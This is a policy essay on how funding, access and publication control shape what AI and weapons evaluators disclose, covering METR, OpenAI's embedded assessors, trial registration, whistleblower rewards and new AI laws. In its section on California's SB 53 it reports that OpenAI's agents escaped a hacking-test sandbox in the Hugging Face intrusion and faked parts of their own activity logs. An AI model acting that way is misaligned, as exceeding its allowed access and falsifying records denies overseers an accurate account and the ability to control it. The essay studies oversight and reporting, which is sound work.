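On July 30, 2026, the office removed the links to 25 years of its annual reports from its website on the orders of its director, Amy Henninger, according to Babel's *Pentagon closes access to weapons test reports*, which summarizes a Bloomberg article. The Pentagon moved the reports to a site that requires a military access card. An official explained that adversaries could use AI to combine scattered unclassified facts into detailed profiles of American weaknesses.

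The concern is reasonable, since many harmless facts can add up to a harmful one, but it is a poor reason to remove old reports. Any foreign intelligence service that wanted them had up to 25 years to download them, so the removal hindered the public more than it hindered spies. Even after the removal, anyone who knew a file's address could still open it on the same website as of August 17, according to the Project on Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group that republished the collection.

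Members of Congress can still get these reports. But one law requires an unclassified version that officials can share freely, and another requires the Pentagon to post reports to Congress on a public website. According to POGO, the removal appears to violate both laws.

The office had restricted its findings before. It produced two versions of its report on 2021. The fuller one, for Congress and internal use, was marked "controlled unclassified information," a label for material that is not secret but that officials may not distribute freely. The public version left out how many F-35s were ready to perform missions. Raymond O'Toole, then the acting director, said that restricting the fuller version kept sensitive details from adversaries. Grazier obtained a copy of that version and published it. After members of Congress objected, the Pentagon promised to make the next report public in full,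 according to Air Force Times' *Pentagon says it will reopen weapons testing reports to public*.

Congressional pressure had not worked as quickly this time. Warren and Norcross asked for the reports' return and for answers by August 26, but in early December there was still no sign that the Pentagon had restored the links. In July, the Pentagon also used the "controlled unclassified" label to block the release of GAO's yearly report on the F-35. POGO's *The Bunker* (2026) quotes a GAO official as saying this had not happened to any of GAO's acquisition reviews in two decades of F-35 reports. With fewer public reports, outsiders will find it harder to tell whether the cuts did any damage.

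Congress protected the director's right to speak to it, but others could limit what the director disclosed without removing that right. The secretary of defense controlled the staff, the Pentagon controlled the website, and the President can replace the director. A law against editing a tester's report is of limited use if the tester no longer has an expert to write the chapter on electronic warfare.

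### Who pays AI evaluators and who lets them in

METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face intrusion, relies on donations and has said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though they have given it free access to models and computing credits. But METR can't test an unreleased model or read internal records unless the company agrees, and the company might not invite it back after a harsh report. An evaluator in this position depends on the company's permission, so the company is its patron even if it pays nothing.

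Better access can also come with less control over publication. For its August 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5, METR received more inside information than usual, and in return OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. The trade may have been worthwhile, because even a fully independent evaluator has little to publish without information. METR disclosed the condition, so readers could take it into account, and said that none of its other published reports had needed such approval.

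In October 2026 METR published a review that found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring (Claims Journal, *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System*, 2026). The review appeared three weeks after OpenAI dismissed METR's technical contact and two of his colleagues, when bad news was especially unwelcome. OpenAI deserves some credit for opening its systems to METR, but one published review can't show how freely its staff now talk to METR or what reviews the company has turned down.

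Governments can fund evaluators without money from companies. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation both test advanced models, but mostly under voluntary agreements with developers. At a summit in November 2023, leading companies agreed to let governments test models before release. Politico reported in April 2024 that most of them had not yet given the British institute pre-release access.

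Government evaluators also have patrons. In 2025 the British and American governments removed the word "safety" from their institutes' names and put more emphasis on national security. The change may be sensible, but it shows that a government can change what evaluators look for without disputing any of their results. Both governments also want AI companies to invest in their countries, and the American government buys AI for its military. Although a publicly funded institute doesn't depend on the companies' money, it still answers to a government that wants those companies to succeed.

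| Evaluator | Who pays | Who grants access | Who can end or weaken the work | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon test office | Congress, through the defense budget | Congress, by law | Congress, the President and the defense secretary | The director writes the report, and the Pentagon runs the website |
| METR | Donors | The AI company | The company, by refusing access | Usually METR, but OpenAI had to approve the GPT-5 report |
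| UK AI Security Institute | The UK government | The company, usually by agreement | The government or the company | The institute |
| OpenAI's internal safety staff | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI |

Commercial testers usually have less control over publication than METR. Irregular, for example, reported the problem with its exercises to the AI developers that had hired it. A contractor has good reasons to tell its client first, but the client then decides when the public finds out.

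### Assessors inside OpenAI

On September 12, 2026, Sam Altman pledged to let independent evaluators work inside OpenAI with the same access as employees. Anthropic had already made a similar pledge. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, announced a pilot in which METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire will assess how well OpenAI's models are aligned and how well its safeguards and monitoring work. The company set protocols for agreeing on the scope of the work, resolving disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing the findings.

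Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to run the pilot, but argues that it falls short of employee-level access. OpenAI said the pilot fulfilled its commitments under the White House Accord, which Mowshowitz finds plausible, but did not mention Altman's stronger pledge. He worries that the company is backing away from that pledge, though he hopes it will use the pilot as a step toward fuller access.

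The difference matters because an employee can come across a problem that nobody thought to list. Anthropic found its fourth security incident only while gathering records for METR that an assessor with a fixed scope might never have requested. But an assessor with an employee's access could also see trade secrets that the company's rivals would pay a great deal for. This concern is practical, since Anthropic is an investor in Goodfire. OpenAI's rules on conflicts of interest therefore protect the company as well as the public.

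OpenAI's protocols also provide for "responsible disclosure" periods. In computer security, this normally means that someone who finds a flaw gives the company time to fix it before publishing. A fixed delay of 90 days would protect users without letting the company suppress the finding. A delay that lasted until OpenAI declared the problem fixed would let it control publication, because some problems in AI systems have no complete fix. Similarly, if OpenAI could end an assessment at any time without giving a reason, an assessor who found a serious problem early would have to wonder whether OpenAI would let the work continue.

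### The dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness team

Outside assessors depend on people inside the company to explain what they see, and OpenAI changed who some of those people are in the summer of 2026. The Financial Times reported that at the end of July the company disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson's denial of August 18: "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

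The two sides agree on more than the headlines suggest. According to TNW, OpenAI has not disputed that senior staff in existing teams now handle the separate risks. Dylan Scandinaro, who had led Preparedness, moved to work on the implications of self-improving AI. Whether these changes amount to disbanding the team depends on whether a team means a set of duties or a group of people working together under one leader.

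TNW presents arguments for both a central team and specialists placed within product teams. When one central team has the whole picture, outsiders know whose judgment to question later. But the rest of the company may not act on that team's warnings, whereas a specialist who sits with the engineers can get a problem fixed the same afternoon. The Pentagon makes much the same argument for putting its testing specialists under the executives who run weapons programs. The danger is also the same, because specialists inside a product team may have to delay their own colleagues' launch. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, which made launches especially valuable.

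In early August OpenAI slowed its next model after finding that the model's hacking abilities had reached a critical threshold. So someone at the company could still stop a launch after the change. It is less clear who made that decision, and the Preparedness team might have done most of the work before July. A better test would be a case where the risk specialists and the product's leaders disagreed and the record shows who won.

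### The cost of keeping testers at a distance

Independence can leave analysts too distant from decision-makers to be heard, which is easy to overlook when a patron is behaving badly. Wayne Abba, who worked for the analyst who predicted the A-12's overrun, observed that decision-makers ignored analysts who were far from them. The A-12 analysts had the right number, but the officials who needed it heard from the program's managers far more often. Officials are likely to trust colleagues they have known for years over analysts they don't know, and they are usually right to do so.

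Suppose a weapon has ten serious faults. A distant tester reports nine, but managers act on only a third of the reports and fix three faults. A tester who works closely with the managers reports only six, but they act on two-thirds and fix four. The weapon is better in the second case, even though the tester was less candid. But the distant tester leaves a record of six reported faults that the managers did not fix, so Congress or a later manager can still act on them. Nobody outside the program will know about the four faults that the close tester left out.

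The test office avoided part of this problem by working closely with programs without answering to them. Its staff worked on test plans from early in a program, so they knew the weapon well by the time they judged it. Generals took the office's deputies seriously, and the law required its report before full production. Losing senior deputies may therefore have hurt the office more than one would expect from the number of posts lost.

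Embedded assessors at AI companies are getting some of the Pentagon test office's closeness to the work, but nothing like its legal power. No law stops OpenAI from releasing a model before METR has finished evaluating it. The company could come close to the Pentagon's old arrangement by promising assessors a fixed term, letting them publish after a set delay, and holding a launch until they have reported to the board. This promise would still be weaker than a law because the company could withdraw it, though everyone would see it do so.

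## Registration, confidential reporting, rewards and the new AI laws

An AI company can withdraw a promise to its evaluators at any time, so legislators have turned to binding rules. Most of these resemble rules that medicine, aviation or finance adopted after a scandal or an accident. In some of those fields, researchers have compared what people disclosed before and after a rule changed.

### Declaring a trial's main outcome in advance

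A trial of a heart drug may record deaths, heart attacks, blood pressure and the width of arteries. If the drug does nothing and each of ten unrelated measures has a 5% chance of showing a benefit by luck, the chance that at least one will is about 40%. Researchers who can choose the main measure after seeing the results can then report a success without saying anything false.

Registration removes that choice. Before the trial, the researchers record in a public database which outcome they will use to judge whether the treatment worked, and anyone can later compare the published paper with the entry. Readers can also learn from the entry that the trial exists, so they can be suspicious if no result appears.

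Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, looked for an effect of registration in 55 trials of heart drugs and supplements funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), a US government agency. They included only trials costing more than $500,000 a year, because nearly all trials of that size get published. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 reported a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with two of the 25 published later. All of the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, had been registered before publication.

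One finding suggests that registration was responsible. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the main one. If the researchers could have chosen their main measure after seeing the results, nearly half of these trials might have reported a success, not far below the earlier rate of 57%.

Kaplan and Irvin also checked some other explanations. The later trials did not face tougher comparisons, since about 60% of the trials in each period compared the treatment with a placebo. Companies had not withdrawn either, because 23 of the 25 later trials had industry money or donated drugs. (Earlier papers often left out their sponsors, so the two periods can't be compared on this point.)

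But the two groups differed in other ways. Ordinary heart care had improved, which left less for a new treatment to add. NHLBI took a direct part in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside investigators had started most of the earlier ones. More than half of the earlier trials, but few of the later ones, used a main outcome such as blood pressure or artery width, which a drug can improve without preventing illness. This last difference explains little of the drop, because among trials whose main outcome was death or illness, the share reporting a benefit still fell from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21.

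The timing is a bigger problem. Funding for 18 of the 25 later trials began before 2000, the year the registry opened, so those researchers could not have declared their main outcome there before starting. Registering halfway through still limits researchers who haven't seen the results, but less than registering at the start. None of the 55 trials appeared between 1997 and 1999, so the data can't show whether the change came with the registry or a few years earlier. Kaplan and Irvin decline to say that registration caused the change.

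Later studies point to a smaller effect. In 2017 Odutayo and colleagues compared about 1,100 published trials and found that registered trials were only slightly less likely to report a positive finding than unregistered ones. Researchers also depart from what they registered. In 2009 Mathieu and colleagues reported that nearly a third of properly registered trials had published a different main outcome. When they could judge the effect of the switch, it usually favored a significant result. Ben Goldacre's group checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals and found outcomes missing or added without disclosure in 58.

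Some journals go further and accept a study before anyone knows its results. In psychology, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens found in 2021 that 44% of such papers supported their first hypothesis, compared with 96% of ordinary papers. Researchers may save this format for hypotheses they doubt, which would exaggerate the difference. But unlike registration alone, the format also removes the incentive to get a positive result in order to be published.

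Reporting rules do little if nobody enforces them. US law requires many clinical trials to post their results within a year of finishing. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre found in 2020 that only 41% had met the deadline, and the government had not yet fined anyone for missing it.

### Confidential reports from pilots

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. They told United, which warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

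The FAA set up a reporting program the next year. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to an agency that could take away their licenses, so since 1976 the reports have gone to NASA, which has no power over pilots. NASA removes names and other identifying details and adds reports to a public database.

A federal regulation bars the FAA from using these reports to punish anyone, unless they concern an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of a violation some other way, it can still find the pilot at fault. It will waive the fine or suspension if the pilot sent NASA a report within ten days, broke the rule inadvertently and has had no other violation in the past five years. The waiver does not cover crimes, accidents or incompetence.

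Pilots, air traffic controllers and others have filed more than two million reports. This is good evidence that people will admit mistakes when doing so is safe, but nobody knows how many mistakes went unreported before 1976. Flying has become much safer since then for many reasons, including a ground-proximity alarm the FAA required after the TWA crash. NASA warns that the database can't show how often a problem occurs. For example, pilots have an extra reason to report an error the FAA may already have noticed.

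A confidential report also doesn't oblige anyone to act. In November 2018, between the two 737 MAX crashes, a captain used the reporting system to complain that the plane's flight manual was inadequate. U.S. airlines kept flying the MAX until the following March.

Research teams could copy the most important feature of the aviation reporting system, which is that the recipient neither pays nor punishes the person reporting. Anonymity would be harder to copy, because only a few engineers could have reported that a particular missile loses its target in rain, whereas thousands of pilots might have drifted off course on a given day.

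### Formal dissent at NASA and the nuclear regulator

Engineers may also need to object openly, before a decision is final. After the shuttle Columbia broke up in February 2003, the accident board recommended that NASA create a separate technical authority. This office would control the shuttle's technical requirements and every waiver of them, get its funding directly from headquarters, and have no responsibility for cost or schedule. Before the Challenger accident, the booster manager could waive a launch constraint himself.

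NASA set up the authority in 2005 and reorganized it a year later to work through the engineering departments of its centers. An engineer who disagrees with a program's decision can send a formal dissent up this separate line, as far as the head of the agency if necessary.

In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its chief safety officer stated on the record that the shuttle Discovery was not ready to fly, because foam might again break off its fuel tank. Michael Griffin, who ran the agency, listened to them and decided to launch. They did not appeal, since the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle. Discovery's safe return doesn't prove that Griffin was right, but he knew about the objections when he took the risk, unlike the officials who launched Challenger. The case is weaker evidence about whether a junior engineer would have gotten the same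 hearing.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has had a formal dissent procedure since 1980. An employee who thinks a decision is wrong can file a "differing professional opinion." It goes to a review panel that includes someone from a list the employee proposes, and then a senior manager decides. The employee can appeal and can ask the agency to publish the file.

Michael Peck, a former senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, used the procedure in 2013. He argued that a newly discovered fault could shake the plant harder than its license allowed, and that the plant should shut down until its owner showed that it was safe. The agency rejected his opinion in 2014, holding that the plant could withstand the shaking. But his managers had to answer him in writing, and outsiders could read their reasons.

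This procedure did not prevent the commission's worst lapse of recent decades. In late 2001 its staff suspected cracks at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio and drafted an order to shut it down for inspection, but the commission let the reactor run until February 2002. Workers then discovered that acid had eaten almost through the reactor's steel lid. The commission's inspector general concluded that it had delayed the shutdown largely to save the owner money.

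Neither agency has the data for a proper before-and-after comparison, because nobody counted the objections that engineers kept to themselves before the procedures existed. A rise in formal dissents could mean either that staff felt safer objecting or that managers were making worse decisions.

### Paying people who expose fraud

In 2010, Dyck, Morse and Zingales looked at who had exposed 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees had exposed 17% of them, more than either auditors or the SEC.

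Their most useful comparison was between health care, where employees exposed 41% of the frauds, and other industries, where they exposed 14%. Because the government pays many medical bills, an employee who reports a false one can sue under the False Claims Act, as Nira Schwartz did against TRW, and typically keep 15% to 30% of any money recovered. The difference might instead arise because billing fraud leaves records that many employees can see. The economists found no sign that the rewards had produced more frivolous suits.

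Of the employees who spoke up and whose names became known, 82% said they had been fired, had quit under duress or had seen their responsibilities change significantly. People who expect speaking up to end their careers may need more than a promise of protection.

Congress increased the rewards for whistleblowers under the False Claims Act in 1986. The number of suits by private individuals rose from about 30 in fiscal 1987 to more than 500 ten years later. The change in the law clearly led more people to come forward, though not every suit had merit. The Justice Department declines to join most of the suits, and the ones it declines usually recover little.

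The SEC's own program pays 10% to 30% of penalties above $1 million. It received about 25,000 tips in fiscal 2024, but more than 14,000 came from two people. A regulator that offers rewards therefore needs enough staff to sort the tips, or it may miss a good one among thousands of useless ones.

Rewards also depend on there being a penalty that the whistleblower can share. False optimism about the A-12 cost the government money that it could reclaim, but an AI company that leaves a failed test out of a system card may owe nothing. California's AI law offers whistleblowers no share of its fines.

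### Hotlines and the cost of retaliation

Most employees report problems inside the company first. In 2020 Stubben and Welch studied about two million internal reports from more than 1,000 US companies. Companies whose employees used the hotline more had fewer lawsuits and smaller settlements over the next three years, so an increase in reports may be less worrying for an executive than no reports at all. But the study can't establish that the hotlines prevented lawsuits, because a well-run company may have both a busy hotline and fewer serious violations. The data also came from a firm that sells hotline services.

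Heese and Pérez-Cavazos had a better way to isolate the effect of fear of retaliation. American states raised their unemployment benefits at different times, and each increase reduced the income workers in that state would lose if they were fired. When benefits rose, workers filed more safety complaints with the federal workplace regulator. The increases had nothing to do with whistleblowing, so a change in how the law treated complaints can't easily explain the result. An AI researcher with millions of dollars in unvested equity could lose much more than unemployment benefits would replace, so protection would have to cover equity as well as wages.

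### What the AI laws require

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the law as letting companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while giving the state power to check. One of the report's contributors has since joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

The law's main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*, these developers must publish a framework that includes the thresholds at which they would consider a model's abilities dangerous. They can change the framework but must publish the change within 30 days. This is a weak form of registration, because a company can move a threshold after seeing a test result but can't do so secretly. The law also forbids lying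 about catastrophic risks and requires a quarterly summary of the risks from using the company's models internally.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the incidents that a developer must report to the state, including model tampering that causes serious harm, a loss of control that leads to injury, and a model deliberately evading its developer's safeguards. The report can be brief and does not have to include logs. Under the wording reproduced by Counsel Stack, a legal database, it must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and say whether the incident involved internal use.

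New York's RAISE Act copies much of this but allows 72 hours instead of 15 days, as Pozza, Scott and White explain in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act also creates an office that can write further rules. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual audits. In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office.

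| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 | European Union, AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 2028 | August 2025 for these models, with fines possible from August 2026 |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | AI Office |
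| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | "Without undue delay," which a voluntary code sets at 2 to 15 days |
| Protection for insiders | Mainly staff who work on severe risks | None in the act, but the state's general law covers public dangers | Yes, with a confidential channel | EU whistleblower directive, from August 2026 |
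| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher |
| Known use | No incident report made public | Not yet in force | Not yet in force | None publicly known |

The American fines are small relative to the developers' revenue. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in more than $1 million a day, and the leading developers are much larger. The fine alone is unlikely to persuade a company to report bad news that it expects to delay a product launch.

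### The first test of California's law

According to Mission Local, a state emergency official said at a hearing on August 10 that the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Yet the intrusion looked like the kind of event the law was written for, and OpenAI had already announced it publicly.

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. That reading is debatable, because the statute exempts a model's deception of its developer during an evaluation designed to bring out that behavior, and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. Mission Local reports that OpenAI's agents also faked parts of their own activity logs. But deception counts only if it shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe, and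 officials could reasonably have decided that this deception did not.

A sensible reason for the exception is that a company that had to report every alarming test result might run gentler tests. However, developers discover many of their models' worst limits during testing, so the law requires the least reporting at the stage when a warning would be most useful. The law could exempt what a model does inside a test but require a report whenever the model gets out of the test environment.

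The state can't easily tell who is complying, either. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53." Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for stricter rules, complained in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to, including some on losing control of a model, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*. The attorney general has announced an investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion.

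California's law exempts the incident reports from public-records requests, so outsiders can't check them. The reports go to the governor and legislature, and companies can have trade secrets redacted, according to CalMatters (2025). The state's first summary is due in 2027. NASA's confidential aviation reporting system hides the pilot's identity but publishes what happened so that others can learn from it. California withholds what happened as well, so developers can't learn from each other's accidents.

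In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had earlier opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The request may be sincere, and a stricter law would also stop competitors from gaining by disclosing less. In November, a report the governor had commissioned recommended wider incident reporting, mandatory independent testing and power to order an emergency shutdown (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). These proposals would need new legislation to become binding.

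### Audits and who chooses the auditor

From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they follow their own frameworks. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer, and a summary and redacted report must come out within 30 days, according to the software distributor Carahsoft. New York lawmakers dropped a similar requirement from the RAISE Act, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* notes.

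The main weakness is that the developer still hires the auditor. An experiment in Gujarat, India, shows how much this can matter. Factories there had to pay private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors routinely reported readings just below the legal limit. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator to change the arrangement for a randomly chosen group of factories. The regulator assigned these factories' auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors recheck some readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories then polluted less.

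This is stronger evidence than any of the before-and-after comparisons because the researchers assigned the rule at random. It can't show which of the changes mattered most, and measuring smoke is easier than judging whether an AI company's safeguards work. Still, Illinois could copy the central fund and random assignment without changing what its auditors do.

The scope of an audit matters too. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to investigate the Hugging Face intrusion, but they could examine only 18 days of activity, although the company had noticed irregularities in May. They also agreed not to judge how well its safeguards had worked or how it had responded, Mission Local reports. The investigation therefore did not cover whether managers had ignored warnings. In *The people building the most powerful AI* (2026), Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation,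 argues that auditors should have guaranteed access and that companies should have to preserve their logs.

California took a smaller step in September. One of two new laws sets criteria for organizations that verify AI systems. The other creates a registry of auditors by 2029, after which only registered auditors may audit compliance with state law, though a registry alone does not require any company to hire one. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported both laws, while a software trade association objected that California was setting its own standards before national and international ones existed. The objection has some merit, because there is no agreed way yet to audit an AI developer, and an early standard could turn into a checklist.

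### Protection for AI whistleblowers

SB 53 protects employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the attorney general, a federal authority or a superior. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. The final version mainly covers staff whose job is to assess or manage severe risks, so a product engineer who discovers the same danger may not be covered. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the threshold for a catastrophic danger at more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

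They prefer the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Charles Grassley introduced in May 2025. It would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if the company has broken no law. Federal employees have had similar protection for decades. A company might object that engineers could disclose its secrets over a danger that their colleagues consider remote. Limiting protected reports to the government and the company's own managers reduces that risk.

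Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill seems to protect an employee who talks to an outside evaluator. These protections might not have helped the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026, even if everything they said about their conversations with METR is true. The two OpenAI employees who reportedly warned executives about poor monitoring would have a stronger case, because they went to people in charge.

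In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, extending them to contractors. Congress had not enacted them by late August. A separate draft, the Great American AI Act, would also protect whistleblowers and require audits twice a year, but it would freeze state laws on AI development for three years, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). It could therefore replace the state rules before anyone has measured their effects. In September, House Republican leaders gave no sign of planning a broad AI law, as Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*.

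The European AI Office opened an encrypted channel in November 2025 through which insiders can anonymously report breaches of the AI Act. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has also protected workers who report such breaches. If a company dismisses someone who has made a report, it must prove that it had another reason, whereas in the United States the burden of proof often falls on the employee of a private company. Many of the people who build the most advanced models work in California. They can use the channel but can't count on European courts to protect their jobs.

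### Matching the rules to the pressures

The table lists the ways patrons influence reports, a rule that addresses each, and the evidence that the rule changes what people disclose.

| Route of pressure | Rule that addresses it | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Funding depends on good results | Declare the test and its main outcome in advance | Moderate. Reported benefits fell sharply in large heart trials, but broader comparisons found a small effect and many researchers ignore their declarations |
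| Milestones and launch dates | A technical authority with its own budget, and formal dissent | Weak. Individual cases show objections reaching the top, but there is no count from before |
| Competition between companies | The same reporting duty for every large developer | Untested. The US state laws are too new, and California's covers few incidents |
| Promotion and fear of dismissal | Confidential reports to a body that can't punish, and protection against retaliation | Moderate. Workers filed more complaints when losing a job cost them less, and pilots have filed millions of reports |
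| Insiders lose more than they gain by speaking | A share of the money recovered | Moderate. Rewards brought many more suits, but also weak claims, and they work only where there is money to recover |
| The company pays its own auditor | Random assignment and payment from a central fund | Strong for pollution audits in one Indian state, untested for AI |
| Secrecy rules | Confidential reports to officials allowed to see the details | Weak. Outsiders can't see whether officials receive or use them |
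| Publication control | A legal deadline for publishing results | Weak without enforcement. Most US clinical trials missed theirs |
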